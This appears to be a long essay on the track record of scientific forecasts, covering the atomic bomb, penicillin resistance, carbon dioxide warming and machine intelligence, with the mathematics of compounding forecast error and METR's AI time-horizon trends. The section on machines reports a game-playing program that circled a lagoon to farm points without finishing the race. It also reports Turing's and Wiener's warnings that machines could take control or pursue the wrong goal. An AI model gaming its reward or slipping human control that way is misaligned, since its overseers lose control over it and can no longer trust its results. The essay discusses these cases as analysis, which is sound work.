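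A British committee's 1941 report had more influence, and that committee existed because of two other refugees, Frisch and Peierls. In March 1940 most physicists thought a uranium bomb impossible, because over 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the two considered pure uranium-235 instead. They assumed that each split nucleus released 2.3 neutrons, and that a neutron travelled 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting another nucleus. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface. They calculated that gains and losses would balance at a radius of 2.1 centimetres, or about 600 grams. In a sphere well above that size, the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second, so in less than a quarter of a millionth of a second one neutron would become as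 many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

The 600 grams was a serious underestimate. According to a note added in 1994, they had overstated how readily neutrons split the nucleus by a factor of about three. A neutron therefore travels about three times as far before splitting one, so the critical radius is three times as large and the critical mass, which grows with the cube of the radius, is nearly thirty times as large. The one-kilogram bomb they suggested would not have exploded. The plant they imagined, producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, would have needed six months rather than six days to make a critical mass. Their main conclusion still held, because a country prepared to spend enough could produce even the larger amount. They had also warned that the critical size was the one uncertain part of their case.

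Frisch and Peierls also foresaw some of the bomb's effect on strategy. They expected no shelter to protect people on a large scale, so they thought the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use one in return. They therefore argued that Britain should start work even if it never intended to attack with the weapon. This is the basic idea of nuclear deterrence, and they described it five years before anybody had a bomb. They were less accurate about how their own side would behave. They thought Britain might consider the bomb unsuitable because it would kill so many civilians, but the Royal Air Force was burning German cities by 1943, and in July 1945 the British government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan.

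The most ambitious forecast was *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), in which seven scientists in Chicago, Szilard among them, tried to work out what would happen after the war. It is dated 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics. Control of uranium would also fail, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and very probably had large deposits. Without international control, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

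The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told government advisers in the spring of 1945 that the Soviets might need twenty years. Spies inside the project helped the Soviets, which Franck and colleagues had not mentioned. But Franck's group had good reason to think that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb on their own without taking much longer.

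Their forecast of when other countries would catch up with the United States was less accurate. In 1955 the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet total did not pass the American one until the late 1970s. They also underestimated how powerful the bombs would be. They described a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT as ten years away, but the first test was about that powerful, and by 1954 the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb some 750 times stronger.

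Franck and colleagues had little faith in deterrence. They thought a country afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and that the victim would struggle to retaliate because it would have to deliver its bombs by air. They saw only two ways to be safe: international control, or dispersing the big cities so that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth attacking. Governments did neither, but submarine-launched missiles later made it very hard to destroy a country's ability to retaliate, which removed much of the advantage of striking first.

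No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't prove the fear of a surprise attack was mistaken. The world has been through the nuclear age only once, and it came close to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) cautions that the development of a world-changing technology comes "with no guarantee it would turn out the same way twice." He was writing about how scientists built the bomb, but the same is true of the decades that followed.

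The scientists had also asked for a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought an attack without warning would destroy the trust that an agreement required. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* records that the government's advisory committee rejected the idea. Talks on international control failed in 1946, as Franck and his colleagues had feared, but nobody can tell whether a demonstration would have saved the talks. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies and had started his own programme.

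### Penicillin

In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) warned that although too much of the drug would not poison a patient, too little could be dangerous. Doctors had only just begun to give it to civilians. Bacteria in a laboratory became resistant when he exposed them to doses too weak to kill them, and he said "the same thing has occasionally happened in the body". He thought anybody might one day be able to buy penicillin in a shop, and imagined a Mr X who treats his own sore throat with too small a dose, breeds resistant streptococci, and infects his wife. She develops pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies.

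Fleming predicted resistance to penicillin far more confidently than he had predicted the drug's success, which reverses the usual order. In 1929 he suggested that penicillin might treat infections, but he couldn't purify it, and he admitted that the concentrated form was far more active than he had imagined. Predicting more resistance in 1945 was fairly easy, though, because it had already appeared in a few patients.

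*The discovery of antibiotics*, by ReAct, a network that campaigns against antibiotic resistance, says that Alexander Fleming's predictions soon came true. He was right that resistance would develop, but the claim gives him too much credit for predicting the cause, which he expected to be underdosing. In one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948, even though doctors controlled the doses. The resistant bacteria made an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and some bacteria had carried it before anyone used the drug.

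Suppose a hundred of the billion bacteria in an infection make the enzyme. A dose large enough to kill all the others leaves those hundred without competitors, and they can then spread to the next patient. Fleming's advice to "use enough" does not prevent this. Doctors nevertheless told patients for decades to finish every course of antibiotics. Trials have since found that shorter courses work as well for many infections. Shorter courses also give resistant bacteria less of an advantage.

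Fleming's Mr X story was wrong in its details. Britain restricted penicillin to prescriptions in 1947, which kept it out of the shops but did not stop resistance. The streptococcus that causes most bacterial sore throats still responds to penicillin eighty years later. Fleming also did not mention farms. Around 1950, producers discovered that small doses of antibiotics made animals grow faster, and they went on to expose bacteria to weak doses on a far larger scale than patients like Mr X could.

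His general forecast was still correct. Researchers estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Hardly anybody in 1945 seems to have disputed his warning, so people neglected it more than they opposed it. He was also right about two happier developments. He expected streptomycin, then newly discovered in America, to enter medical practice, and he thought chemists might produce better versions of penicillin. They produced several, including methicillin, which doctors began using around 1960 against bacteria that made the enzyme. British researchers reported resistance to methicillin within about a year.

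### Coal and the Earth's temperature

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, calculated how the Earth's temperature would change if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose or fell. The ground gives off heat as infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb some of it. Arrhenius estimated how much they absorb from an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the moon. The moon's rays pass through more air when it is low in the sky, so he could compare the heat that arrived at different angles. He also allowed for a feedback, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

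Arrhenius found that when carbon dioxide increases in geometric progression, temperature rises in nearly arithmetic progression. Each time the amount of carbon dioxide is multiplied by 1.5, the temperature rises by about 3.4°C. By this rule, a doubling would add about 5.8°C (3.4 × ln 2 / ln 1.5). By 1908 he had lowered his estimate for a doubling to 4°C. Climate scientists now estimate about 3°C, so he was right about the form of the relationship but somewhat overestimated the warming.

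Svante Arrhenius wrote his 1896 paper on carbon dioxide and temperature to explain the ice ages, and it does not predict that burning coal will warm the planet. It includes a passage by his colleague Arvid Högbom, who estimated that burning the world's 500 million tons of coal a year added carbon dioxide equal to about a thousandth of the amount already in the air. Högbom thought that the weathering of rocks removed about as much, and that the industrial contribution would be temporary.

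Arrhenius made the forecast in a popular lecture in Stockholm that February. In *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, Crawford (1997) reports that Arrhenius expected the sea to absorb five-sixths of the carbon dioxide and gave two periods, 500 and 3,000 years, for a warming of 3 to 4°C. Crawford describes the increase in carbon dioxide as a doubling and says the sea would shorten the wait from 3,000 years to 500, but neither can be right. The sea would lengthen the wait, because it removes carbon dioxide from the air. With annual emissions equal to a thousandth of the carbon dioxide in the air, the amount there would rise by half in 500 years if all the emissions stayed in the air, and in 3,000 years if only a sixth did. Under Arrhenius's own rule, a rise of half also gives a warming of 3 to 4°C.

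The concentration has risen by about 45 per cent in the 130 years since, more than twenty times as fast as he estimated. He expected a sixth of the carbon dioxide that people emit to stay in the air, but nearly half does, which explains a factor of almost three. Most of the remaining error arose because his calculation kept coal burning at its 1896 level, and emissions from fossil fuels are now about 25 times what they were then.

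By 1908 Arrhenius had the figures for a much better forecast. In *Worlds in the Making* he noted that coal consumption had risen from 510 million tons in 1890 to 890 million in 1904, about 4 per cent a year. Yet he concluded only that industry might change the air noticeably in "a few centuries". If he had assumed that the 4 per cent growth would continue and kept his other assumptions, he would have predicted a rise in carbon dioxide of one half in about 110 years, or by around 2015. That would have been a good forecast, though partly by luck, because two errors would have offset each other. Emissions have grown more slowly than 4 per cent a year, and the sea has absorbed less than he thought. He had some reason for caution, since Jevons had already shown that British coal use could not keep growing at a similar rate.

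Other scientists had doubts about the physics. Knut Ångström, a physicist at Uppsala, criticised both the lunar data and Arrhenius's use of them. His own measurements suggested that the carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. Many scientists accepted this for decades. They overlooked the thin upper air, where heat escapes to space and extra carbon dioxide still matters. Even Högbom had decided by May 1895 that a shift in the Earth's poles explained the ice ages better.

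Newspaper readers had little chance of judging the dispute. Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History* reproduces a 1902 Alabama report that credited Arrhenius with a theory that humans would go extinct as coal heated the Earth almost to boiling point over tens of thousands of years. In fact, he expected warming to bring benefits. He told his audience in 1896 that their distant descendants would live "under a warmer sky", and in 1908 he wrote of better climates and richer harvests, especially in the colder regions. The magazine *Distillations* connects the 1908 passage with his coming from a cold country.

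This optimism depended on the error about pace. Warming of 3.4°C over 3,000 years is about a tenth of a degree a century, slow enough for farmers to change their crops and for coastal towns to move inland over many generations. The Earth is now warming by at least a tenth of a degree every decade. He also judged the change from Sweden, although many more people live in places that are already hot.

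### Machines that outstrip their makers

The computing pioneers made forecasts that can so far be only partly checked. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines learned to think, they would soon overtake humans. He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He expected intellectuals to resist for fear of losing their jobs.

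Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, made a more specific argument in *Science* in 1960. His evidence was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned to play draughts and could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener inferred that a machine could exceed its maker's abilities while still following the maker's rules. He added that it would act so quickly that people might not notice a mistake in time to stop it. He imagined a machine that had learned war from simulated games and sacrificed everything its owners cared about to pursue a victory on points. He concluded that people should make quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

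Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine has no will of its own and that whatever it does follows from its program and inputs. This is true, but it doesn't answer Wiener, who was worried about what might follow from them. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same three targets, and it scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. It did exactly what its designers had rewarded, as Samuel would have expected, but the result wasn't what they wanted, which was the kind of outcome Wiener had feared.

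I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, is the least tested of these forecasts. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this depends on how much each redesign adds. If the first redesign improves a machine by 10 points on some scale, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total improvement never exceeds 20 points. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, the total keeps growing until something else runs out. Good gave no evidence about which would happen.

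I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Machines have since surpassed people at chess, Go and a growing number of scientific and programming tasks, which bears out part of what Turing and Wiener expected. AI systems now help build their successors, although people still direct the work. Whether that process will keep accelerating, and whether people will lose control of it, remains untested.

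Like Arrhenius, Good was unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the 1990s he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction". He still accepted the mechanism he had described, but he had changed his mind about where it would lead.

### A known mechanism and a dominant quantity

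One explanation of these successes is that each forecaster understood a mechanism that acted on the single quantity that mattered most to the outcome. The physics of neutrons multiplying or carbon dioxide trapping heat doesn't depend on who is involved or what they think. If this explanation is right, the forecasters' errors should mainly be about timing and how people respond, which depend on many things at once. Arrhenius fits this well, and so do Frisch and Peierls if their thirtyfold error in the critical mass counts as an error about how long the work would take.

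Fleming fits this pattern less well, because he was wrong about much of the mechanism. His forecast still held because almost any heavy use of penicillin favours resistant bacteria, whether or not the doses are too small. This resembles the argument that an endpoint can be foreseen when the path cannot. Forecasting is difficult in computing because there is no agreed measure of intelligence, as there is of neutrons or carbon dioxide. Good's forecast needed such a measure, but Wiener's did not, since a machine can pursue the wrong purpose at any level of ability.

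The Franck Report mainly forecast how rival governments would respond to the bomb, which no physical quantity determined. It badly underestimated the power of the weapons, the part of the forecast closest to physics. But it was right about the arms race and the first few years of its timetable, because the scientists understood the motives of the governments involved and knew that the necessary science was public. David Sarnoff's forecast of home radio likewise rested on what people would want to buy.

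A forecast based on a known mechanism can also be wrong. In 1971 the atmospheric scientists Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated in *Science* that a fourfold increase in dust and other fine particles in the air might cool the Earth by as much as 3.5°C. They thought this could be enough to trigger an ice age if it lasted for several years. Such particles do reflect sunlight, and industry was producing more of them. But governments soon limited some of this pollution, and the calculation had overstated the cooling and understated the warming from carbon dioxide. Schneider withdrew the conclusion within a few years.

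Like Arrhenius, Rasool and Schneider had a mechanism and a quantity, but they chose the wrong quantity, airborne particles. They might have noticed that rain washes most particles out of the lower air within a week or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries and accumulates. A forecaster could therefore give more weight to quantities that build up. This rule seems sensible, but it is easy to propose now that we know carbon dioxide had the larger effect.

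### Forecasts of equal standing that failed

Historians remember Szilard, Fleming and Arrhenius largely because events proved them right. Grace chose to study Szilard because people had already cited him as someone who predicted a disruptive technology and successfully acted to reduce the danger. Hindsight selection therefore makes foresight look better than it was in these cases, though it had the opposite effect in Rosenberg's examples.

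Looking only at the warnings that came true also makes it hard to learn what good forecasters have in common. Suppose scientists published 200 reasoned warnings, ten of which came true, and nine of those ten relied on a known mechanism. Whether warnings that relied on a mechanism were more likely to come true depends on how many of the 190 failed warnings also relied on one. If 171 did, then nine of 180 such warnings came true, or 5 per cent, which is the same as the rate for all 200 warnings. If only 19 did, then nine of 28 came true, or 32 per cent.

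Several of those who failed were at least as eminent as those who succeeded. Rutherford had a Nobel Prize and knew more about the nucleus than Szilard did, although his remark was literally true of the means available in 1933. Groves knew better than the Chicago scientists how hard it had been to build the factories, which may be why he overestimated how long the Soviets would need. The Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet, who won a Nobel Prize in 1960, wrote in 1962 that infectious disease had been virtually eliminated as a significant factor in social life by the middle of the century, although he had seventeen more years of evidence about resistance than Fleming had in 1945.

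These counterexamples are also famous, so they are no fairer a sample than the successes. A fair sample needs a rule that selects forecasts before anyone looks at the outcomes. A researcher could take every Nobel lecture in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1930 to 1970, write down each statement about later consequences, and have judges score them without knowing the speaker's reputation. The Nobel Foundation publishes the lectures whether or not their forecasts prove correct, so the sample would include the failures. The judges would have to mark separately any warning that people had acted on.

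## How forecast error grows with time

A fair sample of old forecasts would show how often people misjudge distant events. They do so partly because small errors compound, whoever makes the forecast. A small error in a growth rate multiplies with each further year, as does one in a step of an argument with each step that follows.

### Chains and alternative paths

Suppose a forecaster predicts a specific path of ten steps, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the previous one has happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The full path is unlikely even though the forecaster judged the last step as accurately as the first.

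Errors in estimating the chance of each step compound over the whole path. A path of ten steps has a 35 per cent chance if each step has a 90 per cent chance, but only a 3 per cent chance if each has a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who puts each step at 80 per cent, give or take ten points, is therefore unsure about the path by a factor of twelve.

The probability of each step in this calculation has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Otherwise, a sceptic can make any prediction look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. In 1900, a programme to pave most American roads might have seemed no more than 50% likely. Once millions of voters owned cars, it was close to certain, so a forecast that includes mass car ownership as an earlier step should use the higher probability.

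A forecaster can reasonably predict an endpoint that people can reach by many paths, even when each path is unlikely to succeed. If ten independent paths each have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 68 per cent.

Paths to the same endpoint are rarely independent, however, because they usually share some steps. If all ten paths share the same first five steps and then separate, the chance of reaching the endpoint falls to about 32 per cent. All the ways a superintelligence might kill people, for instance, require somebody to build one and the machine to have a reason to kill. Paths can also be substitutes, so that if one fails, another becomes more likely. If optical fibre had failed, telephone companies would have spent more on satellites. Ten paths with an 11 per cent chance each can give the endpoint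 any probability from 11 to 100 per cent, depending on how the paths are related.

### Growth rates

If two quantities grow from the same starting value, one by 20 per cent a year and the other by 30 per cent, the second is 1.17 times as large as the first after two years. With ordinary year-to-year variation, a forecaster might not be able to tell which rate is correct. After thirty years the first has grown 237-fold and the second about 2,600-fold, so the second is about eleven times as large.

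Arrhenius made this kind of error about coal. He failed to allow for a 25-fold growth in emissions, which came from an average increase of only 2.5 per cent a year over 130 years.

The same disagreement looks much smaller when forecasters predict a date instead of a level. A quantity growing at 20 per cent a year takes thirty years to grow 237-fold, and one growing at 30 per cent takes about twenty-one. Two forecasters who assume these rates differ elevenfold about the level in thirty years, but their dates for 237-fold growth are only about nine years apart.

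### Trend forecasts

A forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from a few years of uneven data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how quickly errors should then grow. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each change starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a shock lasts.

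The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, and extends that average *t* years ahead. The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. First, *t* new shocks occur. If they are independent and each has variance *K*², together they have variance *K*²*t*. Second, the estimated drift is slightly wrong. As an average of *m* changes, it has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies it by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*². The total variance of the forecast error is therefore

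*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

With ten years of data, the part in brackets is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 7.4 times as large at twenty years as at one. More data would help only with the drift, and even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would have a typical error about 4.5 times as large at twenty years as at one. Not knowing the size of the shocks increases the errors by the same factor at every horizon.

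Farmer and Lafond tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. Starting from each year in the records, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implied. The model matched them once Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year. With this correction and ten years of data, the typical error at twenty years is about 9.9 times the error at one year, rather than 7.4. The match is less impressive because they chose the size of the carry-over to fit the errors, although the same value had to fit all twenty forecast horizons.

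The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone making a forecast at a technology's outset doesn't know whether its costs will clearly fall.

They applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year. If that trend continued, the price would be about $0.15 in 2030, but the model's 95 per cent range runs from about $0.02 to well over a dollar. There was only about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, so a forecaster could be fairly confident that the price would fall but very unsure how far.

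The direction of change was even safer to predict for computing hardware. Transistor costs fell so fast that the simple formula, with ten years of data, implies roughly a 22,000-fold fall over twenty years, give or take a factor of about six. This supports Albright's explanation of why the 1967 forecasts about computers did so well.

Checking a trend against a second method may add less confidence than it seems to, because both forecasts may share the same error. Some forecasters predict costs from the total number of units produced instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

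Errors need not keep growing if something pulls a quantity back to its usual level. Suppose half of any departure from normal disappears each year. The typical error then never rises more than about 15 per cent above its one-year value, however far ahead the forecaster looks. The hour-long journey to work in Wells's forecast was a habit that tended to return to its usual level. Such a forecast can still fail if the usual level itself changes.

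### The length of tasks that AI can do

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It also gave three doubling times for the best models' horizons, each based on data from a different starting date. The table projects growth from 320 minutes at each of these rates, using a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

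| Data used | Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 6 working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 44 working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 14 working years |

The fastest and slowest projections differ almost fivefold after one year and about 110-fold after three. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had to choose between trends like these early in 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, because recent growth might have been faster, and put the chance of more than about 40 at only one in five. Within a month, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she concluded that her guess was too low.

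The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years. When METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though it tested largely the same models. The projections also assume that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, so the trend since then includes the easier part, which is a reason to doubt that the same rate will continue.

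An error in the doubling time eventually distorts a forecast more than an error in today's horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, every later projection is wrong by the same factor. A 10 per cent error in an 89-day doubling time makes almost no difference at first, but after a little over three years it also makes the projection wrong by a factor of 2.3.

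The rate of progress may itself be changing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report of November 2026 on Anthropic's internal work. METR estimated that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose that a given rise on the index always doubles the time horizon, and that horizons used to double twice a year. They would now double between 3 and 5.6 times a year, and after three years the horizon at the fastest rate would be more than 200 times as long as at the slowest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the report in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warned that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

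New measurements have not yet settled which projection is right. METR had warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

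A time horizon measures only capability, the first step towards a technology's consequences. METR notes that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job, because the standard tasks it uses come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those from AI companies' records of their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, so the exact ratio for OpenAI is uncertain.

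If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag by about five doublings, which is fifteen months on the fastest trend and almost three years on the slowest. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean real work is on a slower trend of its own. Someone who could predict both trends would still have to work out how employers, voters and governments would respond.

### When small differences decide the outcome

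The weather is the best-known example of a chaotic system. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to repeat part of a computer weather simulation by typing in numbers from an earlier printout, which had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days. Thirteen doublings are enough to turn an error of 0.000127 into one of about 1. During the second month the two runs lost all resemblance.

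Scientists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. It limits forecasts more severely than an uncertain growth rate does, because better measurement helps little. If errors double every four days, halving the initial error keeps the forecast useful for only four more days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about forty.

Even so, people can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, because the sun's height determines the average temperature whatever the weather on a particular day. It is hard to say whether history resembles the weather in this respect, since nobody can run history twice from nearly the same start.

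In the 1980s, the economist Brian Arthur studied how the adoption of new technologies can depend on early accidents. In a simple model, a town starts with one steam car and one gasoline car, and each new buyer copies the car of a randomly chosen owner. After thousands of sales, the share of gasoline cars hardly changes, but mathematicians have proved that it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The first few buyers have a large influence on the result, and nobody can know beforehand what they will choose.

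A forecaster who waits does much better. If 80 of the first 100 buyers choose gasoline, its final share will very probably be between 71 and 87 per cent. This is one reason the outset is a particularly bad time to forecast. But real buyers don't only copy one another. Gasoline cars overcame their poor start because they became better and cheaper.

### Processes with a ceiling

Forecasts can also be more accurate further into the future when a process has a known upper limit. The share of households that own a device, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent. Such shares often follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few households are left without the device.

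Suppose 1 per cent of households own a device today. On a logistic curve, the ratio of owners to non-owners grows by the same percentage every year. One forecaster expects this ratio to grow by 30 per cent a year, and another expects 50 per cent. After fifteen years, the first expects 34 per cent of households to own the device and the second expects 82 per cent. The first expects ownership to reach 90 per cent nine years later than the second does, but both expect it to exceed 99 per cent after forty years.

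The telephone spread much less steadily than this. The share of American households with one fell from about 42 per cent in 1929 to about 31 per cent in 1933, because many families could no longer afford it. Extending the trend of the 1920s would have given a badly wrong forecast for 1940, even though it would have been right to predict that nearly every household would eventually have a telephone. The share did not reach 90 per cent until about 1970.

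A forecaster must get the ceiling from another source, because early data barely reveal it. Take two logistic curves that start at 1 and grow by about 35 per cent in the first year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they differ by only 3 per cent. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

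Some measures of AI have an obvious limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. That rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, and it may stop well short if some of the tasks are impossible or badly described. But even a correct forecast of its final level would not show how well agents would do on longer tasks.

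An apparent ceiling may also prove too low. An assumption of one telephone per household would have been wrong for mobile phones, since the world now has more mobile subscriptions than people. A technology's use can also fall after reaching its ceiling. Most American adults, for example, now live in homes without a landline.

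## Early language, fire and printing as precedents

A forecaster with no trend to extend and no upper limit to rely on can still look for a precedent. Some people compare AI to the origin of speech. The first speakers, they argue, could see that talking helped them hunt together and warn one another of danger, but could not have foreseen that it would lead to law, science and cities. They conclude that people today, who can see that AI writes letters and computer programs, likewise cannot see what it will lead to.

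Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes a stronger version of the argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He thinks the first speakers would have missed even the near-term effects of language. He retells a friend's story about cavemen around a fire 100,000 years ago, one of whom excitedly points out that they are all talking. Another asks whether he has finished with his bone. Kelly thinks this scene could never have happened, because people can recognise such a change only after it is over.

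### How speech led to cities

Chimpanzees learn from one another how to crack nuts and fish for termites, but their techniques hardly improve from one generation to the next. Humans copy more faithfully and also teach, so an improvement often survives until somebody adds another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, which turns forwards but not back. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich adds that large, well-connected groups keep more of what they learn. His best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia around 12,000 years ago. He argues that the few thousand islanders gradually lost skills such as making bone tools, because in a small population a skill can be lost when the last person who has mastered it dies. Some archaeologists reply that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed.

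Speech helps people keep and build on what earlier generations learned. A child can learn to crack nuts by watching, but watching won't teach it where to find water in a drought that comes once in forty years. An old person can describe the place. Words also represent abstract ideas such as exact numbers compactly, according to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), and taxes and contracts would be hard to manage without exact numbers. Weblogsky's *Humans and tools* (2009) reports Kelly's view that the chief advantage of language is that it lets a mind question itself, rather than that it allows communication.

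A simple model suggests why nobody would have noticed the early effects of speech. Suppose people invent techniques by combining old ones, and each generation adds 2 per cent to the stock but forgets 3 per cent. The stock then shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation. If speech cuts the forgetting to 1 per cent, the stock grows by about 1 per cent a generation. Nobody would see the difference in a lifetime, but after a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, the stock would be about 21,000 times its original size.

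*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, lists eight changes in how living things organise themselves and pass on information. The list runs from replicating molecules in primitive compartments, through the genetic code, sex and multicellular bodies, to human societies with language. Genes and sentences both combine a few kinds of unit into a practically unlimited number of messages. A speaker with 1,000 words can form a billion three-word strings, though most are nonsense, whereas a vervet monkey has only a handful of alarm calls.

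If AI belongs on this list, as the comparison with language implies, its effects could be enormous. But the list can't show how well people foresee such transitions, because the first seven happened before people existed.

### When people began to speak

Estimates of when the first speakers lived differ by a factor of ten. *The mystery of language evolution* argues for a late date because of the pattern of innovation. Stone tools improved only now and then for more than two million years, and clear signs of symbolic activity appear well after the first *Homo sapiens*. The paper also argues that neither complex tools nor the control of fire shows that their makers could talk. The linguist Shigeru Miyagawa once held a similar view. *How did human language emerge?* (Dizikes, 2015) reported his theory that language appeared 50,000 to 100,000 years ago and quickly acquired a grammar as complex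 as today's.

Some archaeologists have suggested an even later date for language, because art flourished about 40,000 years ago. *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out that most of this evidence comes from Europe, while people had already spread from Africa to other continents by around 70,000 years ago. A capacity for language that first arose in Europe could not easily have reached all of them. Since every human group has language, the article concludes that at least the capacity for it is 150,000 to 200,000 years old.

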